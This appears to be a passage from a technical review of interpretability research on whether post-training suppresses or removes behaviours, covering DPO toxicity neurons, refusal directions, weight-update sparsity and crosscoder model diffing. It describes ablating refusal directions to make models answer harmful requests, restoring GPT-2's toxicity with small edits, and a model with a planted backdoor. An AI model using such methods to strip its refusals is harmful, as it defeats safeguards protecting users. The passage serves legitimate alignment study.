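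Patching all four groups of neurons matched or exceeded the effect of DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close in the other two models. This result makes the explanation look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers patched only the neurons whose changes had reduced toxicity. Patching only those whose changes had increased it raised GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.853. The patches also use averages, which poorly represent a neuron that responds strongly to a few words and hardly at all to others.

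Yang and colleagues avoided the selection problem in a further experiment that used no information from the DPO-trained models. They changed activations by 1% in the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with or against the probe. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO had in all four models, though the text matched real Wikipedia continuations less well.

These results revise part of Lee and colleagues' account of how DPO lowers toxicity. Lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a minor part of the effect, and most of it comes from small changes in what neurons across the whole network add. The results support the rest of the account. The value vectors in all four models kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their originals, even at a learning rate ten times higher than Lee and colleagues had used. Like Lee and colleagues, Yang and colleagues think KL regularisation is the likely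 reason the vectors changed so little. They added a KL term and tuned its weight to preserve language quality, but did not report a run without it.

A small edit can restore GPT-2's toxicity even if DPO suppressed it mostly through other neurons, because strengthening one set of toxic signals can outweigh thousands of small changes elsewhere. The restoration still shows that GPT-2 kept the ability to produce toxic text, but it doesn't show that the edit reversed what DPO had done.

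Other work suggests that a short list of toxic vectors is incomplete. According to *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), vectors that look non-toxic can promote toxic words when their activations are negative, and combinations of these vectors could rebuild toxic content after the obviously toxic ones are deleted. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting an existing unlearning method to toxicity and proposes a method that acts on several layers at once. If the list is incomplete, removing toxicity would take much more than deleting a few neurons, and a model without its 128 most toxic vectors might still be able to produce toxic text.

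Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful abilities in these models are only "thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the network might expose them. Their measurements make this plausible, but they did not try to restore toxicity in the three newer models, so the direct evidence of recovery comes from GPT-2.

### Knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence in newer models

Commercial post-training is much broader than a single DPO run against toxicity. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with publicly released tuned versions, mainly from the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. For each family, they used the developer's instruction-following model and another that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The supervised Llama model comes from the separate Tülu project, so the Llama comparison does not follow one model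 through successive stages.

The researchers first tested factual knowledge. They had the models judge statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then patched activations from a true statement into a false one, one layer and token at a time, and mapped where this pushed the answer toward "TRUE". The maps were almost the same before and after post-training. For Llama and its instruction-following version, the correlations were between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven datasets, one of which contained facts from the fine-tuning data. These correlations slightly overstate the agreement because the researchers set the lower half of the values in every map to zero. Some individual points still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The only clear exception was a Mistral model that answered "TRUE" to most false statements in one dataset, so the test could not work there.

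Patching between models is more informative about removal. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned model almost always worked, so the tuned model could still use knowledge as the base model had represented it. Copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training kept the old representations usable and developed new ones alongside them. They present these results as heat maps without success rates, so it is hard to say how often each kind of transfer failed.

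They also found that the Llama base model and its instruction-following version represent truth similarly. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gives a truthfulness direction, which can be used as a probe or to steer the model's answers. On the instruction-following version, the base model's probes and that version's own probes differed in accuracy by less than four percentage points. The base model's direction could also flip the tuned model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as effectively as the tuned model's own direction.

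Developers want tuned models to keep their knowledge and their ability to tell true statements from false ones. These results therefore show that broad post-training can preserve useful mechanisms, but they provide little evidence about behaviour developers are trying to eliminate, such as toxicity.

Refusal changed much more, from 21% of harmful requests in the Llama base model to 98% in the instruction-following version. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, then tested whether the base model's direction controlled refusal in the tuned model. The table shows the percentage of requests that each tuned model refused, counting answers that began with phrases such as "I can't" as refusals.

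| Tuned model | Harmful, no change | Harmful, own direction removed | Harmful, base direction removed | Harmless, own direction added | Harmless, base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 0 | 87 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 | 68 | 27 |

In Llama and Gemma, the base direction had little effect. In Qwen, removing it cut refusals from 85% to 13%, which is most of the effect of removing Qwen's own direction, although Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction had little effect there too. The supervised Tülu model was another exception, refusing 85% of harmless requests when the researchers added the base direction. Post-training does not always replace the base model's way of refusing, and the outcome seems to depend on the model and the training recipe.

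Even where the direction changed, the change does not show that post-training removed the original signal. Earlier research that Du and colleagues cite found that a tuned model's refusal direction also works in its base model, so the base model's later layers can already turn that signal into a refusal. Post-training may have given those layers a new, stronger signal. The weaker original signal could have disappeared, or it could still be present but unnecessary.

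Finally, Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons explain why tuned models differ from base models in confidence. These neurons sit in the last MLP block and make the distribution of token probabilities sharper or flatter while barely changing the ranking. Du and colleagues picked ten in each model and found that base and tuned versions shared eight to ten of them, with very similar weights. They therefore conclude that entropy neurons cannot account for the difference in confidence.

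The evidence does not quite support that conclusion, because the comparison covers the neurons' output weights but not how strongly the neurons activate. In GPT-2, DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors but did change how often the model used them. The same could be true of entropy neurons, and measuring their activations in both models on the same text would help test this.

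## Which weights reinforcement learning changes

The GPT-2 experiments left open whether the KL restraint kept the weights close to their original values during DPO. Other researchers have since compared the weights of much larger models before and after reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty. They use weight-difference analysis, which subtracts each weight matrix of the starting model from the matching matrix of the trained model,

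ΔW = W_after − W_before,

and then measures the size, sparsity and rank of the difference.

### Size, sparsity and rank

The usual measure of an update's size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Sparsity is the share of entries that are zero, so an update with 80% sparsity leaves four in five weights unchanged.

Rank is the number of independent directions in which ΔW can change a layer's output. The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds these directions by writing the matrix as a sum:

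ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The input directions v₁, v₂ and so on are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions u₁, u₂ and so on. Each term takes the part of the input that lies along v, multiplies it by the singular value σ and outputs the result along u. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. Here are two small updates:

```
A =  0.2  0    0        B =  0.1  0.1  0.1
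     0    0    0.1           0.1  0.1  0.1
     0    0.3  0             0.1  0.1  0.1
```

Update A changes only three of the nine weights, but its singular values are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so it has the full rank of 3. Update B changes all nine weights, but its only non-zero singular value is 0.3, so it has rank 1 and can change the output in only one direction. A 4,096 × 4,096 update can have full rank even if it changes only one weight in each row and column, or about 0.02% of the total.

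### Sparse updates in almost every matrix

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares ten publicly released models with the models their training started from. The ten cover seven algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, which train a model on its own scored answers, and preference methods such as DPO. The paper counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. By this count, training changed between 4% and 32% of each model's weights, which the paper summarises as 5–30%.

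Supervised fine-tuning changed 85–94% of the weights in the models that were checked. Most of the ten models went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the full path from base to tuned model probably changed most of their weights. The sparse updates from reinforcement learning are only the last stage of that path. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an exception because DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model, with more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning that changed 14% of its weights.

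The changed weights were spread across the layers. Nearly all matrices had similarly sparse updates, except those in the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. In the four models with reported ranks, the average update had 99.2–99.8% of the maximum possible rank. This rules out an update confined to a few directions. However, scattered changes easily produce full rank, as matrix A shows, and rounding the weights for storage adds more of them. A full-rank update can still have most of its size in a few directions, so it would be more useful to know how quickly the singular values fall.

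Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained two models from the same starting points, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. One was trained with DPO and the other with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The retrained models scored slightly higher than the originals, 41.9% against 40.3% on average for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME. Between 90% and 94% of their weights matched the originals within 10⁻⁵, and all of them matched within 10⁻⁴. The looser match is weak evidence because 10⁻⁴ is 200 times the peak learning rate, and many weights of the starting model might also match that closely.

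Different runs tend to change the same weights. The table shows how many of one run's changed weights also changed in the other, and the overlap expected if each run's changed weights were random.

| What differed between the two runs | Overlap, as a share of each run's changed weights | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% and 60.6% | 36.7% and 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% and 67.1% | 14.6% and 36.7% |
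| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% and 33.2% | 23.0% and 12.9% |

Mukherjee and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that the starting model contains a subnetwork that partly carries over between training methods. A simpler explanation for some of the overlap is that certain weights are easier to change visibly than others, whatever the training.

### Training without the KL penalty

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO with and without the KL penalty to test whether the penalty causes the sparsity. Training left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. They conclude that neither the penalty nor gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, is a main cause.

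This result counts against the conjecture that a KL restraint explains small weight changes, but it does not settle the question for GPT-2. Two updates can change the same share of weights while one moves them ten times as far, so sparsity does not show how large the changes are. The comparison also covers only one model and one algorithm.

Some restraints remain even without the KL penalty. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so each step mostly makes answers it already gives more or less likely. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also show in *The Path Not Taken* that a common clipping rule limits the KL divergence from a single step when there is no penalty. In their run without a penalty, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily, without jumps.

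Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause of sparse updates is training on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Supervised fine-tuning usually changes most of a model's weights, but fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers left 91% of them unchanged. Only 7–8% of the weights stayed unchanged in two models that went through DPO without first being fine-tuned on similar data. Since DPO always uses a reference model, using one is not enough to keep updates sparse. But these comparisons mix different public models and training settings, and the learning rate may account for part of the difference.

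### Changes too small to store

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with only seven bits for the fraction. Neighbouring BF16 values differ by about 0.4–0.8%, so a weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006. Rounding erases any change smaller than half a step.

Reinforcement learning changes weights by very small amounts. The standard optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size, so a weight typically moves by about the learning rate or less, however large the gradient. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99%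 had the same BF16 value afterwards. They estimate that a weight of 0.01 would need about 13 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that a step in a 30-billion-parameter model changed about 0.6% of the weights in BF16 but 99.4% in 32-bit precision.

These figures are for single training steps, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues compared models before and after whole runs. Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small changes add up until they are large enough to show in BF16. If a run starts from BF16 weights and keeps such a copy, a weight that looks unchanged at the end has changed on net by less than half the gap between neighboring BF16 values, or about 0.2–0.4% of its value. Without the copy, each small change is rounded away before it can add to the others. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master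 Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) finds that losing these changes acts like a lower learning rate in models that control robots.

So a released BF16 model can accurately be described as having mostly unchanged weights, because it computes with the rounded weights. But this doesn't show that training selected a special subnetwork to change. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that the share of BF16 weights that change grows roughly in proportion to the learning rate until it levels off. Miahi and Belilovsky cite an earlier study in which training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminated the sparsity. That study reported identical performance but, as the paper on robot models points out, gave no numbers.

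Learning rate also confounds the comparison with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning typically needs a lower rate to stay stable, and a higher rate would make the fine-tuning updates denser even if the two methods otherwise affected the weights in the same way.

The number of weights counted as changed also depends on the tolerance. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are less than 10⁻⁵ apart, so the original test can miss real changes. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with stricter tolerances, and the strictest, 10⁻⁸, nearly requires exact equality.

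| Trained model | Algorithm | Changed by more than 10⁻⁵ | Changed by more than 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 18.6% | 24.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 31.5% | 31.9% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 4.0% | 28.2% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 19.2% | 47.6% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 23.0% | 24.7% |

The tolerance hardly affects the DeepSeekMath result, but a smaller tolerance raises the changed share of Eurus 7B sevenfold. Zhu and colleagues instead used a tolerance proportional to each weight's size, which for BF16 is equivalent to testing for exact equality. In their models, reinforcement learning changed 8–64% of weights and supervised fine-tuning changed 81.2–99.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore still changed fewer weights under the better test, but "5–30% changed" does not hold as a general rule. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 62% of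 the weights had changed after more than 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

Rounding probably also partly explains which weights change. Small weights need to move only slightly to reach the next BF16 value. Runs from the same starting model begin with the same small weights, so this alone would lead them to change some of the same weights. Normalisation weights usually start near 1, where a visible change requires a movement of at least 0.002. That is thousands of times the learning rate in Mukherjee and colleagues' runs, which could be why these layers seemed untouched.

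### Updates and the main directions of the base weights

An SVD of the starting weights shows which directions a layer amplifies most. *The Path Not Taken* argues that reinforcement learning changes a model mainly outside these principal directions, while supervised fine-tuning changes the directions themselves. If this is right, reinforcement learning should be less likely than supervised fine-tuning to damage what the model learned in pretraining.

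Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left each weight matrix's singular values nearly unchanged and barely rotated its main directions, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. They also rebuilt each matrix from its largest singular values alone and called the largest entries of the result principal weights. Visible updates fell on principal weights less often than chance would predict, and on small weights more often.

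This second finding is hard to separate from the effect of rounding, since principal weights tend to be large and large weights need a bigger movement to change visibly. When the researchers removed small weights from the principal group, they found even less overlap with the updates. They read this as support for their theory, but rounding would produce the same result, because the remaining weights are the hardest to change.

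They also froze different parts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during training. After 320 steps, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 57.4% when all weights could change, 53.8% when only the principal half could, and 55.4% when only the other half could. This is better evidence because the experiment controls which weights training can change. But the differences are small, and rounding may have slowed training on the large principal weights.

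In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered the internal coordinates of two layers without changing what the layers compute. The overlap between the updates to those layers and the updates in an unmodified run fell to chance level. They conclude that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But rotation also changes which individual entries are small, and reordering moves the small entries to new positions, so the overlap should fall whether or not the geometry steers the updates.

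A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Zhu, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *ISO*, weakens the claim that reinforcement learning avoids changing singular values. The reason is easiest to see by expressing an update in the starting matrix's own singular directions, as *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) does in research on editing facts in models:

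ΔW = Σ α_ij · u_i v_jᵀ, with α_ij = u_iᵀ ΔW v_j.

An update to an n × n weight matrix can be written as a sum of terms cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where uᵢ and vⱼ are the matrix's left and right singular vectors. If the update is small, only the coefficients with i = j change the singular values, and the others mainly rotate the singular vectors. Only n of the n² coefficients have i = j, so in a random update they account for about 1/n of the squared size. With n = 1,500, the change in the singular values would be about 1/√1500, or 2.6%, of the size of the whole update. *ISO* reports about 2% for a reinforcement-learning run and 32% for the supervised fine-tuning before it.

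The researchers also calculated how much each update changed the singular values relative to a random update, for which the ratio is 1. Averages for different types of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 for reinforcement learning and from 89 to 1,364 for supervised fine-tuning. So reinforcement learning shows no strong tendency to protect the singular values, while supervised fine-tuning changes them far more than a random update would. Weight decay could explain part of the supervised fine-tuning result, since shrinking a whole matrix evenly changes only its singular values.

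*ISO* adds an intervention that restores the starting model's singular values in a model trained with reinforcement learning, while keeping the new directions. The trained model retained most of its gains. Putting the new singular values into the starting model, with its old directions, did not produce comparable gains. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore came mostly from the changes in the directions.

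The updates also did more than recombine the inputs and outputs that the starting matrices already emphasised. In a vision-language model, the team tried to reconstruct the trained weights using only the directions of the largest 90% of singular values in the starting weights. The best reconstruction left a median of 87% of the update unexplained, compared with only 1.8% when they kept the original singular values and chose the directions freely.

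### Small differences that redirect, large differences that preserve

Unchanged singular values may look like evidence that a layer's computation has survived, but a matrix can keep them and do something different:

```
before:  2  0        after:  0  1
         0  1                2  0
```

Both matrices have singular values 2 and 1, and both double the input's first coordinate. The first matrix puts the result in the first output coordinate, while the second puts it in the second. If the next layer uses only the first output coordinate, replacing the first matrix with the second stops the signal from reaching that layer. The signal remains in the second output coordinate, so this would be suppression rather than removal.

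Large weight differences can leave a computation completely intact. The rotation experiment in *The Path Not Taken* is an example. In an attention layer, the matrix W_V turns each token's activations x into a value vector, and W_O turns a weighted average of those vectors into the output. Because R·Rᵀ is the identity for any rotation R,

(x · W_V · R) · (Rᵀ · W_O) = x · W_V · W_O.

Rotating an attention layer's value matrix W_V and applying the reverse rotation to its output matrix W_O leaves every output the same, apart from rounding. But a random rotation typically changes W_V by about 1.4 times its own size. Someone counting changed weights could conclude that almost nothing in the layer had survived.

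The same example limits what a small KL divergence implies about weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that if one training step changes the model's outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, the size of the weight change is at most approximately

√(2K/μ).

Here μ is the smallest curvature of the KL divergence along the directions in which training moves the weights. It measures how quickly the outputs start to diverge. If the outputs barely respond to one of these directions, μ is close to zero and the limit becomes very large. For a small rotation of W_V and W_O that cancels out, μ is exactly zero and there is no limit. A KL penalty can restrict weight changes only where they would change the outputs on the training prompts.

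Small weight changes can also have a large effect when many of them push in the same direction. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and switches on when their weighted sum is above zero. Lowering every weight by 0.0001 lowers the sum by 0.1. If the sum was 0.05, the neuron now stays off, even though a weight of 0.01 has changed by only 1%. Similarly, DPO made many tiny weight changes in GPT-2 that added up to a large drop in toxicity.

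For the same input x, a matrix's output changes by at most the largest singular value of the weight difference ΔW times the length of x. When that singular value is small for every matrix in a mechanism, each matrix still produces nearly the same output from the activations it used to receive. The mechanism is then more likely to have been suppressed than removed, although small changes can build up across layers. The bound also explains why the size of a weight change predicts forgetting only weakly, since much depends on where the change falls.

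Researchers could undo part of the weight difference and check whether an old behaviour returns. *ISO* did a test of this kind by swapping singular values, but it measured the reasoning skills the model had gained. A more direct test of suppression and removal would restore the base model's directions in selected layers and check for behaviour that the tuned model had stopped producing.

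## Features found only in the base model of Claude 3 Sonnet

Comparing weights can show where and how much post-training changed a model, but not which concepts the changes affected. In 2024, Anthropic researchers looked at concepts directly by building one list of features for both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. If post-training removes concepts, some should appear on the list as features only the base model has.

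### How a crosscoder compares two models

The crosscoder is an extension of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a single model's activations. The encoder turns an activation vector a into a much longer list of feature activations f, most of which are zero. The decoder then turns this list into an approximation â of the original vector:

f = ReLU( W_enc · a + b_enc )

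â = W_dec · f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the b terms are constants. Each feature i has an output vector d_i, which the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's activation f_i. Training minimises

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ f_i · ‖d_i‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which encourages the autoencoder to describe each activation vector with only a few features. The penalty includes the length of d_i because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every f_i smaller and every d_i longer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet but considered the resulting set of features incomplete.

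A crosscoder reads the activations of two models on the same token and computes one list of feature activations from both. Each feature has two output vectors, one for each model. With B for the base model and T for the tuned model, the loss that Lindsey and colleagues used is

L = ‖a_B − â_B‖² + ‖a_T − â_T‖² + λ · Σ f_i · ( ‖d_i,B‖ + ‖d_i,T‖ ).

Features can belong to only one model because the penalty adds the two lengths separately. Suppose a feature's output vector has length 1 in the base model. Giving it a vector of length 0.1 in the tuned model raises the sum by 10%, but would raise the combined length √(1² + 0.1²) by only 0.5%. The sum therefore discourages small vectors that contribute little. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, notes that penalising the combined length does not produce features exclusive to one model.

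After training, researchers sort the features by relative norm:

r_i = ‖d_i,T‖ / ( ‖d_i,B‖ + ‖d_i,T‖ ).

A relative norm near 0 indicates a feature found only in the base model, a value near 1 indicates a feature found only in the tuned model, and a value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature. The relative norm compares only the lengths of a feature's two vectors, so researchers separately check whether a shared feature's vectors point in the same direction.

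### A million features at the middle layer

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle-layer residual streams of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms in the two models fell into three distinct clusters. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, which together made up less than 1% of the dictionary. The researchers expected these to be features the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning.

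Some base-only features represent exchanges between a human and an assistant that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One activates on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. These features are plausible candidates for removal because a base model has to predict the many fictional and commercial assistants that appear in web text, whereas Claude mostly has to play one assistant.

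Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked the examples and that most exclusive features are not immediately interpretable. They often found clear features by looking at those active on particular tokens of interest, but this search was also selective. The examples show that some base-only features are meaningful, but they are weak evidence about the thousands of others.

Almost all shared features had closely aligned output vectors in the two models, which suggests that they represent the same concept and have the same function in both. In a few thousand, however, the vectors had little correlation or pointed in opposing directions. There are roughly as many of these as there are features exclusive to either model, so counting only the exclusive features would miss much of the difference between the models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these concepts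 in a new way, but did not investigate further. In smaller models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such features tend to activate in specific contexts, often on a single token. Many may therefore reflect changes in how the model handles particular words rather than new uses of broad concepts.

A shared feature with aligned vectors can still belong to a suppressed mechanism. The crosscoder covers only the middle layer, so it can't detect changes in how later layers respond. If a feature for insults survived at the middle layer but later layers no longer turned it into insulting text, the feature would still appear unchanged in the crosscoder.

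### Whether base-only means forgotten

A base-only feature has an output vector near zero in the tuned model, so it adds little to the reconstruction of that model's activations. The tuned model may have lost the concept, but there are other explanations. The concept might seldom be active in the tuned model on the text used to train the crosscoder. It might also be active on nearly every token, in which case the crosscoder can represent it with the constant b_dec instead of a feature. The sparsity penalty can also shrink a vector to zero even when the model still has the concept, a problem researchers later examined in Gemma 2.

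Steering the tuned model with a base-only feature's vector could help separate these cases. If the old behaviour returned, that would show that the later layers can still use the signal. Kassem and colleagues' method includes the reverse test, which steers the base model with directions found by comparing it with a fine-tuned model, to check whether the base model already had the ability. Lindsey and colleagues do not report a steering test of their base-only features.

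A failed steering test would be harder to interpret, because the vector comes from the base model and the tuned model might represent the same concept in another direction. To rule this out, researchers would also need to search the tuned model for a feature that activates on the same text.

### Similar features on both sides

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a smaller model resembling Claude 3 Sonnet before and after it was fine-tuned to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They found nearly as many features exclusive to the base model as to the tuned one. The exclusive features they could interpret were also similar in content, and many in both models activated on text about chatbot behaviour. They call their results preliminary, as Lindsey and colleagues do for the Claude 3 Sonnet comparison.

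The similar numbers of base-only and tuned-only features are hard to explain if the former are deletions and the latter are additions. Post-training could delete many concepts and add few, or the reverse, so there is no obvious reason for the numbers to match. The similar content of the two groups is even harder to explain this way. If both models have an exclusive feature for an assistant refusing a request, counting the base model's feature as a lost concept would be misleading.

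Exclusive features also activated about ten times as often as shared ones. Many were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several apparently unrelated kinds of text. This may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues could not interpret most of the exclusive features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

To find out where these patterns come from, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model. They generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known set of concepts, some shared and some exclusive, and trained a crosscoder on them. The relative norms again formed three clusters. Because they knew the true concepts, they could also vary the crosscoder's capacity.

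| True shared concepts | True exclusive concepts per model | Crosscoder features available | Did exclusive features activate more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75 | 4,096 | No |
| 500 | 100 | 1,024 | Yes |

They conclude that exclusive features activate more often because they compete with shared ones for limited space. Suppose a feature is active on a share p of tokens, and each time it reduces one model's reconstruction error by e and adds s to the sparsity penalty. An exclusive feature then lowers the loss by p(e − s) on average, while a shared feature lowers it by 2p(e − s) because it has the same effect in both models. An exclusive feature must therefore be active twice as often to lower the loss by the same amount.

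This argument explains a factor of two, but the observed difference was about ten. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that exclusive features also encode more information, with one feature covering several unrelated concepts. The second toy experiment had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts, so this effect can appear even when there are nominally enough features. The pressure to combine concepts is probably much greater in real models, since one million features had to cover two models and Templeton and colleagues found 34 million insufficient for one.

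Competition for space can also make a crosscoder miss lost concepts. A concept that was rare in the base model and disappeared after post-training contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so the crosscoder may never give it a feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tested this bias in a toy model with 2,048 concepts, including 51 exclusive to each side. All three kinds of crosscoder tested learned the exclusive concepts later in training than the shared ones. A crosscoder trained too briefly would therefore underestimate the difference between two models.

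Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reduce the competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for structure common to both models. Each of these designated shared features had a single output vector for both models and a sparsity penalty 10–20% of normal. The lower penalty lets them activate often, so they account for much of the common structure and leave more room for the other features. Exclusive features then activated about as often as shared ones, and most became interpretable and related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. In a separate comparison involving a model with a planted backdoor, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the backdoor behaviour.

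However, the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features. Competition for space can therefore explain why these features were so active and hard to interpret, but not why the numbers were so close.

Kassem and colleagues reported that designated shared features did not solve crosscoders' problem with narrow fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserved part of the dictionary for each model and kept those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. In the toy model, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or designated shared features, but usually with more false positives. Researchers choose the number of reserved features in advance, so this design can help them find lost concepts but not estimate how many there are.

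### One concept as two exclusive features

The toy model did not reproduce the symmetry. When one artificial model had more exclusive concepts than the other, the crosscoder found more exclusive features for that model. An open replication on Gemma 2 also found unequal numbers of exclusive features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore think the symmetry comes from their models or training setup rather than from crosscoders themselves.

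One possible explanation is that the crosscoder's training text contained too many chat transcripts, which could produce chatbot features on both sides. Training the crosscoder on pretraining text alone reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the symmetry remained.

Another hypothesis is that post-training changes when a concept is active. In the base model, a feature for refusal might activate when an assistant in the text declines a request. In the tuned model, a similar feature might also depend on the human's request, or activate together with a feature for harmful content. The crosscoder computes one activation for each feature, so a shared feature must add its vectors to both models at the same time. If the concept is active at different times in the two models, a separate feature for each model can give a better reconstruction.

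This incentive can be strong. Suppose that a concept has an output vector of length 1 in each model and an activation of 1 whenever it is present, and that λ is 0.2. The concept is active on 100 tokens in each model, but only 20 of those tokens are the same. Two exclusive features can reconstruct it perfectly for a total penalty of 200 × 0.2 = 40. A single shared feature can't lower the total loss below about 116, even with the best choice of activation on each token, because on 160 tokens it adds the concept to both models when only one has it. With enough room in the dictionary, the crosscoder will learn separate base-only and tuned-only features for a concept that both models represent in the same way.

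Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea with artificial activations. Both models drew on the same pool of concepts, but the concepts differed in how likely they were to be active in both models at once. Concepts that were seldom active in both became exclusive features, with similar numbers on each side. The mechanism can therefore produce the symmetry, but the experiment can't show that it did so in the real models, because it assumed that both models had the same concepts. The researchers consider the mechanism a plausible partial explanation.

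If the explanation is right, many base-only features should have a close match among the tuned-only features. Researchers could check this by comparing the output vectors of the two groups. A match would suggest that post-training changed the contexts in which a concept is active. A base-only feature with no match would be a better candidate for a concept that post-training removed. The count of four to five thousand base-only features in Claude 3 Sonnet could be too high if some are halves of split concepts, or too low if the crosscoder missed rare ones.

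### Base-model autoencoders on tuned models

Another way to compare features is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model alone and apply it to the tuned model. If post-training had created many new directions, the autoencoder would reconstruct the tuned model's activations poorly. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such autoencoders often transfer well to tuned models.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 features at three depths and measured how much of the variation in activations each autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Switching from pretraining text to chat text with the same base model increased this share by about 5%. Switching from the base model to its chat version added another 2–3%. The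 change of text therefore reduced reconstruction accuracy more than post-training did.

This result could simply mean that the two models' activations are nearly identical. To check, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on the same pretraining text and selected the tokens on which their activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, the base autoencoder's error on the chat model's activations was still only 0.3–0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Of the features active in either model, 10–50% were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that the tuned model uses the same features in different contexts.

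The low overlap is less conclusive than the reconstruction result. The autoencoder keeps only the 100 strongest features for each token, so even a random change in the activations would replace some of them. Applying random changes of the same size to the base model's activations would show how much of the difference in features is specific to post-training.

An experiment on refusal gives more direct evidence of reuse. In Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues used the base autoencoder to find the 64 features that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and the 64 that did so in the base model. Only five features were in both sets. The researchers then used each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the direction built from the chat model's set reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while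 removing the one built from the base model's set reduced it only to about 70%. The chat model had evidently learned to refuse by using features that the base autoencoder already contained. This may also be why some base models' refusal directions had little effect in Du and colleagues' experiments.

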